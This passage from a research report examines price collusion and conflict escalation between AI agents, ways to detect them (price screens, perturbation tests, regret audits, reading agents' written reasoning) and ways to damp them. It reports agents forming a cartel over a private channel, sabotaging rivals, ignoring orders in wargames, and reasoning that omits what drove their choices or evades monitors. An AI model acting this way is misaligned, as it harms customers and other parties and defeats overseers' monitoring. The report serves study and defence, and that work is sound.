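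Green and Porter assumed that the firms had agreed on the rule explicitly, because it seemed too complicated to arise spontaneously. A laboratory experiment, *Collusion with secret price cuts*, supports this assumption. Participants colluded less when they had imperfect information, but they seemed to settle on ordinary competition rather than use trigger strategies.

Price wars between learning programs can resemble a misunderstanding. In one simulation in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, only one of two Q-learning programs could observe changes in demand. That program lowered its price when demand was high, the other responded as if the cut were cheating, and prices ended up low at every level of demand.

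### What old cartels actually fought about

The best-known test of the model uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, found that the cartel switched between collusion and price wars, and that changes in demand and costs alone could not explain its prices. Porter estimated that the cartel was stable in 75% of the 328 weeks studied, but press reports at the time put the figure at 62%, so the dates of the price wars are uncertain.

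Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found that unexpected changes in demand helped set off the price wars, while signs that a railroad might be cheating, such as an unusually large share of the traffic, had little effect. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used grain prices and reached a similar conclusion, that the wars tended to follow surprises in the New York grain market.

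These results fit Green and Porter's model, but we cannot tell from price data why firms fought. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, studied the letters and contracts of a cartel that sold bromine between 1885 and 1914. The letters show that the threat of a price war helped keep firms complying with the cartel's agreements. But only two of the six price wars arose mainly because firms could not tell whether others were complying. Those two lasted 12 and 6 weeks. Levenstein calls such wars short and mild, although the price fell by 43% in the shorter one.

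The other four were mainly about bargaining, and two of them lasted far longer. In 1905 German producers halved their prices after the American company Dow entered the European market. The price war lasted almost four years. Dow's ability to keep selling at such low prices persuaded its rivals that its costs were lower than theirs, which they had been reluctant to believe. This is close to Blainey's explanation of war, in which opponents fight because they disagree about who is stronger.

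The evidence for accidental price wars is therefore similar to the evidence for accidental wars. The mechanism is sound and probably explains some episodes, but the longest price wars in the cartel with the best evidence about motives were deliberate. Levenstein suggests that even the railroads' price wars may have been real breakdowns caused by cheating and new competitors.

### Do pricing programs really deter each other?

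The threat of retaliation may matter less to learning programs than it did to the bromine producers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market Calvano and colleagues had used, then switched off learning and examined the resulting pricing rules. They found the same apparent punishment. In 92% of pairs, a program that cut its price for one round lost money overall.

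But the programs reacted to a rival's price increase in much the same way as to a price cut. In about nine out of ten pairs, the two programs' rules led back to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so the recovery after a price cut does not show that a punishment had ended. On average, a program could also have earned 17.5% more by following the best long-run plan against its partner. In five pairs that trained until their rules were stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%.

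In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its behaviour. This weakens the case that such programs learn to collude in Harrington's narrow sense, which requires undercutting to be unprofitable. Their retaliation makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a better-planned one can still be profitable. High prices last because the programs have stopped experimenting. Peace between security agents could last for the same reason, and a new version of one agent might launch an attack that the old one never tried.

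### Choices that ease one problem and worsen the other

Making restraint easier usually helps prevent conflict, but it also helps sellers keep prices high. Communication is the clearest example. In Chupilkin's game, the war rate fell from 65% to 42.5% when agents could send messages, but Anthropic's selling agents used a private channel to form a cartel. Messages reduced the number of attacks in Chupilkin's game from 79 to 41 because there were fewer games in which both agents attacked. An agent still attacked a peaceful opponent in 27 games, compared with 25 without messages.

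Transparency has a similar effect. A security agent that can see that a rival's flood of requests came from a software fault has less reason to retaliate. Sellers that can see one another's output don't need to start a price war whenever demand is weak, so they can keep prices high for longer. Porter (1981) showed in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* that when demand is noisier, a cartel using the best trigger price never holds back more output and may hold back less. The bromine producers had fewer price wars as they collected more information about one another. In a conflict, though, transparency can also reveal where a rival is easiest to attack.

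Faster reactions make cheating less profitable, which in theory strengthens both deterrence and collusion. But they also leave less time to find out what happened. Suppose a salt producer cheats for four weeks, and demand varies independently each week, following a bell curve. Checking the price against the $7 trigger each week gives a 41% chance of catching the cheat, and about a 10% chance of a false alarm if nobody cheats. Checking the four-week average once against a trigger of $8.50 gives a 50% chance of catching the cheat and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. But waiting lets the cheat keep four weeks of extra profit. That may be too much for a cartel, but for two security agents a false alarm could be much worse than a late response.

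Similar agents may find it easier to cooperate, even if they meet only once. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. By this reasoning, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning, while others reject it because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Copies can also make the same mistake at the same time.

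Sharing a design is not always enough to sustain high prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs without letting them relearn, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Levenstein cites research finding that collusion among nineteenth-century American manufacturers was less stable when firms had identical products and costs. A firm whose product differs from its rivals' wins fewer customers by cutting its price, so it has less reason to undercut them.

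| Design choice | Effect on conflict | Effect on price coordination |
|---|---|---|
| More communication | Usually reduces it by reassuring both sides | Makes it easier to agree on prices |
| More transparency | Reduces false alarms but can reveal weaknesses | Makes accidental price wars rarer |
| Faster reactions | Make retaliation surer but leave less time to check | Make undercutting less profitable |
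| More similar agents | Can help them cooperate, or fail together | Can help, especially if they trained together |

Speed is the partial exception to the trade-off, because slower reactions can both reduce false alarms in a conflict and make high prices harder to sustain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Retaliation deters only if there is a later round in which to retaliate. Chupilkin's game had no later round because the first attack ended it. A pricing program can learn from thousands of failed price cuts, but no government or security agent can learn about war that way. Many crises do happen within long relationships, as in 1914, so past behaviour still matters, but it provides far fewer examples to learn from.

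Fear also matters much less in pricing than in Schelling's game of surprise attack. A seller whose rival undercuts it loses some sales until it responds, so it seldom has reason to panic and cut prices first.

A price war is also reversible, which changes how readily a player should retaliate. In the salt example, a price war that costs 48 deters cheating if cheating raises the chance of war by at least 6.25 percentage points (3/48). If the war cost 48,000, an increase of one in 16,000 would be enough. A side that can do catastrophic damage can therefore deter others with a trigger that almost never fires, and it should not use one that fires by mistake every 40 weeks.

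The salt producers' threat is also easy to believe, since a firm that expects the others to compete does best by competing too. But a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, so its threat to do so may be harder to believe. Letting an automatic agent decide whether to retaliate would make the threat more believable, but would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

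Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model and untrained Q-learning programs, language models start the first round with existing tendencies. In Chupilkin's game, before it had any experience of its opponent, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Claude Sonnet held back "to signal cooperation". A trained Q-learning program, like the one Normann and colleagues gave their participants, also starts with such tendencies.

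### Which lessons carry over

Research on pricing suggests that false alarms can start a conflict even between agents that understand each other perfectly. Retaliation should therefore be limited and temporary, as it is in Green and Porter's model. Restraint can also depend on which two agents are interacting, so an operator who updates one of them should test the new pair before relying on that restraint. Estimates of how long programs take to learn to charge high prices don't apply to a crisis that happens once.

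Competition authorities can learn from the study of war to ask what the parties want. Better information may end a fight between frightened opponents, but sellers gain from high prices, so helping them understand one another could make customers worse off. The authorities should also be careful about treating a price war as proof of competition. The bromine producers fought over market shares and then went back to colluding, much as states may settle a war and return to deterring each other. Green and Porter warned that officials sometimes saw no need to intervene in markets with repeated price wars, even though those wars can hold a cartel together.

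## How can anyone tell that agents are escalating or coordinating?

An observer can look at outcomes, test how the agents behave, or read their internal records. Outcomes such as prices are the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret. Tests are more useful for finding out why prices are high or a conflict is growing, but the tester needs access to the agents, usually to both agents at once. Records can reveal a plan before an agent acts on it, though agents don't always write down their real reasons.

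### Screening prices

Competition authorities often start with a screen, a statistical test that flags suspicious patterns in market data for closer inspection. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof look for patterns that fit collusion better than competition, abrupt changes in how prices behave, and anomalies that competition does not easily explain.

Unusually stable prices are one possible sign of coordination. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, more than tripled. They then looked for pockets of stable prices in 1996–2002 data from petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, and found none.

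Each screen has blind spots:

- **Low variance.** This screen would miss sellers whose software regularly resets prices, because their prices rise and fall all the time. It can also flag a competitive market in which costs happen to be steady.
- **Structural breaks.** A sudden change in prices may mark the start or end of coordination, but agents that priced high from their first day leave no break to find. A break can also have an innocent cause, such as a new tax.
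- **Weak reactions to cost.** Cartels tend to adjust their prices less when costs change. But two agents that always add the same high markup to their costs pass on every change in full, and this screen would miss them.

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if coordination is rare. Suppose agents coordinate in 1% of 10,000 markets, and a screen flags 90% of those markets and 5% of the others. It flags 0.9 × 100 = 90 real cases and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged markets have coordinating agents.

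An OECD column in Competition Policy International (2023) recommends combining several screens, since none catches every cartel. If a second screen had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both screens would flag 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the markets they both flagged would have a real problem. But two screens that use the same prices will often make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

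*Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022) reports that competition authorities mostly use screens to open investigations or decide which to pursue first. The OECD (2013) warned that screens do not prove a cartel and cannot distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. With pricing agents, the main question is often whether collusion is explicit or tacit.

### Forcing a move

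In a perturbation test, researchers change one agent's action and observe how the other reacts, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a program to cut its price. Banerjee's *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tested reactions in both directions. Two neural-network sellers had learned to charge about 1.65 in a market where the competitive price is 1.47. Holding one seller's price about 0.16 higher for five rounds led the other to raise its own by about 0.10, and holding it 0.16 lower led the other to cut its price by about 0.06.

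Banerjee interprets this as rewarding price rises and punishing cuts. But as Dorner warned, ordinary competitors also cut their prices when a rival does. Under this experiment's demand formula, when a rival's price falls from 1.65 to 1.49, the price that earns a seller the most in the current round falls by about 0.07. The observed cut was no larger than that, so it is weak evidence of punishment.

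Profits give stronger evidence. Banerjee also forced one seller to undercut the other from a high price, and found that the cut lost money once later rounds were included. Collusion in the narrow sense requires such a loss.

Changing demand makes such tests harder. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, the same price cut can lead to different sequences of prices, depending on how demand changes next. A tester therefore has to repeat the cut many times and compare the average profit with what the seller would have earned without it.

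An auditor who can query the programs directly can find out what each would do in every situation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) does this with pairs of Q-learning programs. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 situations. The auditor draws an arrow from each situation to the one that would follow it. In a collusive pair, most routes back to the usual prices tend to pass through the same situation, in which the sellers punish a price cut.

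Among the most collusive pairs, one situation typically lay on 223 of the 224 routes. Across 1,800 pairs, the size of this bottleneck correlated with the profit gain index at 0.67. The auditor needs no information about demand, costs or the competitive price. But with three sellers that remember two rounds, there are 15⁶ situations, or about 11 million. The method also misses sellers that would punish a price cut forever, because no route leads back from the punishment.

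An authority would also have to confirm that the program it tests is the one that sets prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites the example of Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

### Auditing regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose checking the data a pricing program collects while it is in use. Their audit estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned per round by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Over T rounds,

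regret = the maximum, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the seller's price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit it would have earned at price p in that round, and σ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price.

In Wu and Zeevi's example market, two sellers that always charge the collusive price of 2.08 earn 2.60 each a round. Either could earn 2.78 by charging 1.67 while the other stayed at 2.08, so each has a regret of about 0.17. At the competitive price, regret is zero. Colluding sellers have high regret because the calculation leaves out the retaliation that deters them from undercutting.

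The replacement rule can treat each price separately, which matters when a seller charges different customers different prices. In one of Hartline, Long and Zhang's examples, a seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would earn more, so a simpler test would pass this seller. But the seller would earn more by keeping 0.30 and replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and the audit detects this.

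High regret does not prove collusion, because a badly designed program also has high regret. The audit can also miss high prices that have other causes. In the earlier example, where one seller sets its price weekly and the other responds within minutes, the slow seller's regret is only about 0.004 and the fast seller's is zero.

The audit can also fail when the auditor is unsure of the seller's costs. If the auditor in the example thought each unit might cost the seller 0.83 to make, 2.08 would look like the best response to the rival's price and the seller would pass, even though its true cost is zero. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found the same problem with Q-learning sellers. The sellers' regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but low when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones.

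The audit also needs a great deal of data. For each round, the log must include the price, the sales, and the probability with which the program would have chosen each possible price. To estimate sales at other prices, the original audit requires the program to try every price occasionally. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 ln(2k²/w) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, r is the level of regret the audit is testing for, m is the lowest probability the program gives any price, and w is the acceptable chance of a wrong result. With 10 prices, r at 5% of the highest price, m = 1% and w = 5%, this comes to about 6.8 billion rounds, or 215 years at one round a second.

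Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a bound that grows in the same way, so halving r or m roughly quadruples the data needed. The 2025 version of the audit no longer requires sellers to try every price and instead assumes the worst about prices they never charged. It still needs so much data that its designers consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

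### Measuring whether a conflict is growing

Perturbation tests can also help detect escalation. Take the retailers Alder and Birch, whose agents fight over access to Birch's website. Suppose the logs show that when Birch's agent blocks 10 more addresses, Alder's agent adds 8 new ones in the next round, and that when Alder's agent adds 10, Birch's agent blocks 15 more. The estimated loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows over a full round, is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The conflict is growing because this is above 1.

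This estimate could be wrong if something else drives both agents. During a holiday sale, for example, Alder might check more prices while Birch blocks more traffic, even if neither is reacting to the other. A small, harmless change to one agent's behaviour would test this, but it could miss a threshold, such as a rule that allows 900 requests a minute but blocks everything at 1,000. Small errors in the estimate could also change the conclusion. If each of the two reactions could be 10% higher or lower than estimated, the loop gain could be anywhere from 0.97 to 1.45, so the conflict might be dying down.

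Operators can also track how fast the agents act and how serious their actions are. If the first two rounds are an hour apart and each later gap is 80% of the one before, the gaps add up to at most 60/(1 − 0.8) = 300 minutes, however many rounds there are, so people have less than five hours to step in, even though the first gap seemed to leave plenty of time.

To track severity, the operators need to rank actions, perhaps from slowing a rival's requests to deleting its files. Counting hostile-looking actions is not enough, as the dispute over Wikipedia's bot "fights" showed.

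In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how interaction changes the effect of a small difference in instructions. They gave language models the same personality in two different wordings and had them play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Against four simple programs, the rewording changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the rewording reduced their cooperation by 75 points, from 98% to 23%.

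Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer who tested only against fixed opponents would have underestimated the change for three of the four models.

The comparison only partly isolates feedback. The new wording applied to both agents when two models played each other, but to only one when a model played a program. Three of the four programs also did not respond to what the model did. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from changing two agents at once.

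### Reading what agents write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an auditor might look there for a plan to keep prices high. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well that reasoning matched nine models' behaviour in a pricing game. They compared the influences each model mentioned, such as a rival's price, with those they detected statistically in its decisions, and scored the match, with 1 being perfect.

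Honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. GPT-5 had the highest score for honest reasoning, 0.94, yet it kept prices above the competitive level and reached a profit gain index of 0.56 with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, with an index of 0.98, but its honesty score was only 0.68. Five of the six open models earned less than the competitive profit.

Lee and Park show that a match between an agent's written reasoning and its behaviour is poor evidence that the agent isn't colluding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly described its cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. Someone who read its reasoning could have noticed, so the results don't fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring written reasoning cannot detect collusion. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model's decision. Lee and Park cite research in which models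 that had used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing both what agents say and what they do. The framework gives a group of agents a shared task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and gives two of them a secret channel. A language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. The framework also calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. If the pair's average regret is lower than that of the other agents, the pair has made choices that favour itself.

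| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose choices favoured the pair more than without the channel | Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary shared task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise their own joint score | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents often collude without being told to, and that much of this collusion does not show in their messages. The evidence for this is weak. Even if the secret channel had no effect, about half of the models would show some increase by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about one time in three. The result with the instruction to collude is much more convincing, because 15 or more models would show an increase by chance only about 1% of the time.

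The framework is more useful for showing that agents' words and actions can differ than for detecting collusion between deployed agents. Some agents gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages, while others planned to collude but then made ordinary choices. Its measure of advantage requires a task with a known scoring rule, and the auditor must already know which agents might be colluding. Neither condition usually holds when different companies deploy the agents.

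### When each company sees only its own agent

Testing agents separately can miss harm that depends on how they interact. Q-learning programs mostly stop colluding when they meet a new partner, so an auditor who tested each of two colluding programs with a new partner could conclude that both were competitive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two deployments of one language model bid slightly alike in auctions, which an audit of one agent's bids cannot detect.

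Companies rarely have the data to test the agents together. Alder can tell from its log that Birch's agent blocked its requests, but not whether this was a deliberate response or a software fault. Birch may know which it was, but cannot see what Alder's agent was trying to do. If a third retailer's agent triggered the block, Alder may have no record of it.

A shared log of agents' actions would help if its timestamps were reliable. If agents act every second but their clocks differ by a minute, nobody can tell which acted first. Some markets already have such logs, including the German register of petrol prices. After the Flash Crash, US regulators required a shared record of orders for shares and options, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It does not cover futures such as the E-mini, where the selling was heaviest. A log of prices should go only to the authority, because competitors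 could use it to coordinate.

Agent identifiers would show which actions came from the same agent and who is responsible for that agent. Since 2018, European trading rules have required investment firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm that they came from OpenAI's service. The signature does not identify the customer the agent is working for, and an agent trying to avoid being blocked can leave its requests unsigned.

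Incident reporting mainly covers severe harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. A conflict between agents that costs two retailers some sales, or a gradual rise in prices, would usually fall outside both laws. Reports also tend to come from one company at a time, but to reconstruct an interaction, investigators would need reports from both operators that use the same identifiers and times.

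## What damps a conflict between agents?

A conflict between agents dies down if each round of action and reaction is weaker than the last. An operator can work towards this on its own by making its agent more forgiving or giving it calmer instructions. Other measures depend on whoever runs the system the agents share, or on an agreement with the other side.

### How much an agent can forgive

Tit-for-tat turns one mistake into a lasting cycle of retaliation because each agent copies the other's last move. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat does much worse even when mistakes are extremely rare. Some unconditional generosity solves the problem without inviting exploitation.

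Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. The largest safe value of q depends on how the other player might exploit the strategy. An example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Suppose the other player defects once and then cooperates again. It gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round it loses R − S = 3 if the generous player retaliates, which has a probability of 1 − q. Cheating now and then doesn't pay if

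(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

If the other player always defects, it gets T when the generous player forgives and P otherwise. This is no better than steady cooperation if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The rule has to withstand both kinds of cheating, so the limit is the smaller value, one third. No other plan needs checking, because Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe proved in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) that, against a rule that looks only at the last move, no complicated plan does better than the best simple one, such as always defecting or defecting every other round.

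Now let 1% of moves come out wrong. After a defection, a player cooperates about 33.7% of the time, counting its own mistakes. The long-run share of cooperation, c, then satisfies

c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c), so c ≈ 97%.

Each agent's reaction has a slope of 2/3 instead of 1, so the loop gain falls from 1 to 4/9. A mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one agent forgives. The agents average 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

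| Chance of forgiving a defection | Payoff when both use the rule, with 1% mistakes | Cheat's payoff from defecting every other round | Cheat's payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| One third | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

A forgiveness rate of 10% provides most of the benefit. At a rate of one third, a cheat earns the same 3 points as a steady cooperator, so a cautious designer would choose a lower rate. The cheats' payoffs are calculated without accounting for mistakes.

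Forgiving lowers an agent's score when the agents around it are hostile. Against a player that always defects, an agent that forgives a third of the time scores 0.67 a round, while tit-for-tat scores 1. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, note that generous players do very poorly among defectors until something else has made the population more cooperative. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) recounts a well-known simulation in which 100 rules competed. The rule closest to constant defection seemed to be winning at first. A rule close to tit-for-tat then rose, and the generous rule took over only after that.

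An agent that made a mistake can also help end the feud. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defected by accident accepts one retaliation without hitting back, and both then cooperate again. This would suit accidents like those in Payne's tournament, where only the side at fault knew what had happened. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works even better against players that have.

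Contrition fails if the players disagree about what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues show that if one contrite player wrongly believes the other has defected, the two fall into the same alternating feud as two tit-for-tat players. A wrong entry in a security log could start such a feud. Generosity does not depend on who made the mistake, so it is the safer choice when agents see each other's actions imperfectly.

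Disputes can also spread when an agent deals with many others. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which players sometimes treated one partner according to what another had just done. One player that always defected eventually turned 24 tit-for-tat players into defectors. When the 24 forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours did badly. But when such spillovers are very common, forgiveness no longer contains the damage and mostly rewards the defector, so the best level of generosity falls again. A language-model agent that keeps notes on all its partners in one file might have this problem.

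A longer memory helps less than one might expect. In a version of the game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, an agent that remembers one round must retaliate after at least a third of defections to deter cheating. An agent that counts defections over three rounds can retaliate against a single defection with a probability of only 1/9, but it has to do so in each of the next three rounds, so the expected number of retaliations is still a third. In simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, longer memory increased cooperation only when players also took account of the order of moves.

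All of this assumes that an agent can recover from a single defection, as it could from a flood of requests but not from the deletion of its only copy of a database. The evidence is also limited to mathematics and simulations of very simple players. A language model told to forgive one defection in ten may do so at a very different rate, so it would be safer to have ordinary software make the random choice.

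### Calmer instructions for language models

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested changes that a user without technical training could make. They reran the wargame of Rivera and colleagues, in which copies of one model lead eight countries for 14 days. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

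One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The other three added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. One of these summarised research on escalation, and two were reflection prompts, which told the model to write down private thoughts on a given subject before acting. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
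|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs with the original instructions and none with the de-escalation prompt. They still escalated in the improved versions, but the average score on the last day was about 6.5 instead of 11.1.

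These effects are large for changes that are so easy to make, but all eight countries received the same change, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a calm agent faces an ordinary one. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model in one wargame are far too little evidence for that.

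Lowering the temperature is the less reliable of the two methods. It makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is mild. Elbaum and Panter themselves mention earlier tests in which models differed widely in how much they escalated, even at a temperature of zero.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that other models may respond differently. The evidence on more capable models is indirect and less encouraging. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes tests by Xu and colleagues (2025) of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. Payne's models reasoned about their opponent before every move and still escalated. The subject a model has to think about may matter more than how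 long it thinks. This would fit the gap between the two reflection prompts, though with ten runs each, that gap could be partly chance.

### Limits built into a shared system

The owner of a website, code repository or market can slow down all the agents that use it, whatever their instructions, by capping how often each may act. This rate limit gives people time to step in, though it does not bring the loop gain below 1. At a gain of 1.2, a disturbance grows a thousandfold in 38 rounds. That takes 38 seconds at one round a second and more than six hours at one round every ten minutes.

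A company that slows only its own agent may lose every race for a free place or a cheap item. A limit that applies to everyone, such as Wikipedia's limits on how often bots can edit, removes this disadvantage. But a hidden limit can start a conflict, as when Birch's agent treated a faster rate of reading as an attack. A website can avoid this by telling the agent that it has exceeded the limit and when it may return.

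Well-designed network software responds to such refusals by waiting longer after each one, for example one second, then two, then four. It also adds a random delay so that a thousand copies of one agent that fail at the same moment don't all retry at once. Agents that asked for places in Anthropic's queue 30 times a second could have used the same method, but any agent that did so alone would have got fewer jobs.

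Locks prevent agents from changing the same file at the same time. An agent takes a file's lock before changing it, and the others must wait until the lock is released. The lock should expire after a set time in case its holder crashes. Agents that need several files should take the locks in the same order, since otherwise two agents can each end up waiting for a lock the other holds.

Locks, which programmers have used for decades, work well between programs that only need to take turns. A lock would not have resolved the conflict over the language of Anthropic's program, because the agents were working toward incompatible results and would have fought over the lock too. A lock also works only if the system enforces it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had their own "HOLD" rule, but nothing enforced it.

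When agents' aims really conflict, somebody has to decide between them. Some of Anthropic's agents asked for a human after reaching a truce, but by then the sabotage had happened. An agent that stops to ask also gives its rival time to finish. Freezing the disputed resource for both agents as soon as either appeals would prevent that, although a losing agent could appeal just to cause delay. A manager can settle a dispute inside one company, but two companies usually have no common manager, so the platform where their agents meet would have to settle it.

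### Trading halts after the Flash Crash

Stock markets have the longest experience of interrupting programs that react to one another. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 did not cover individual shares, so US regulators introduced pauses for those within weeks. In 2013 exchanges began to replace them with a system called limit up-limit down, which works in three steps:

1. The system calculates a reference price for each share, based on its average over the previous five minutes.
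2. It blocks trades too far from that price. For large companies' shares the limit is 5% either way during most of the day, and it is wider for many smaller or cheaper shares.
3. If the best available price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

In the Flash Crash, some Accenture shares sold for one cent. Under these rules, with a reference price of $39.98, nobody could have sold them for less than about $37.98 until the reference price moved.

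Separate rules can halt trading across the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies.

Trading halts may speed up the fall they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. The strongest example comes from China, which introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a closure at 7% in January 2016. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening. After the halt, the fall reached 7% within minutes and the market closed for the day. Regulators dropped the system that evening, three days after it started.

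In the US, by contrast, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had helped to calm the market. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so traders in China had good reason to fear the second limit once the market hit the first.

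Neither case proves much about the magnet effect, because prices near a limit are usually already moving fast. Researchers have to separate the pull of the limit from the effect of the news that was already driving prices. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) tried this with detailed data from Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7% a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one. A magnet effect is therefore plausible, but whether it occurs depends on the design of the limits.

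Local pauses can also prevent the trades that keep related prices in line. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rule paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. When the shares in a fund's basket were paused, traders could not easily tell what the fund was worth, or trade the fund against those shares to bring their prices back together, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

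If only one exchange stops trading, traders may move to others. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The limit up-limit down rule therefore applies to all US stock exchanges.

Independently deployed trading programs have been subject to circuit breakers for years, which makes these the best-tested measure here. They are harder to apply to a dispute like Alder and Birch's. If their agents knew that a freeze would follow the next serious attack, each would have a reason to attack first and keep the advantage during the freeze. Undoing the most recent actions would reduce this incentive, and exchanges did something similar in 2010 when they cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices. However, this wouldn't work if an agent had stolen a secret, because the theft can't be undone.

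### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

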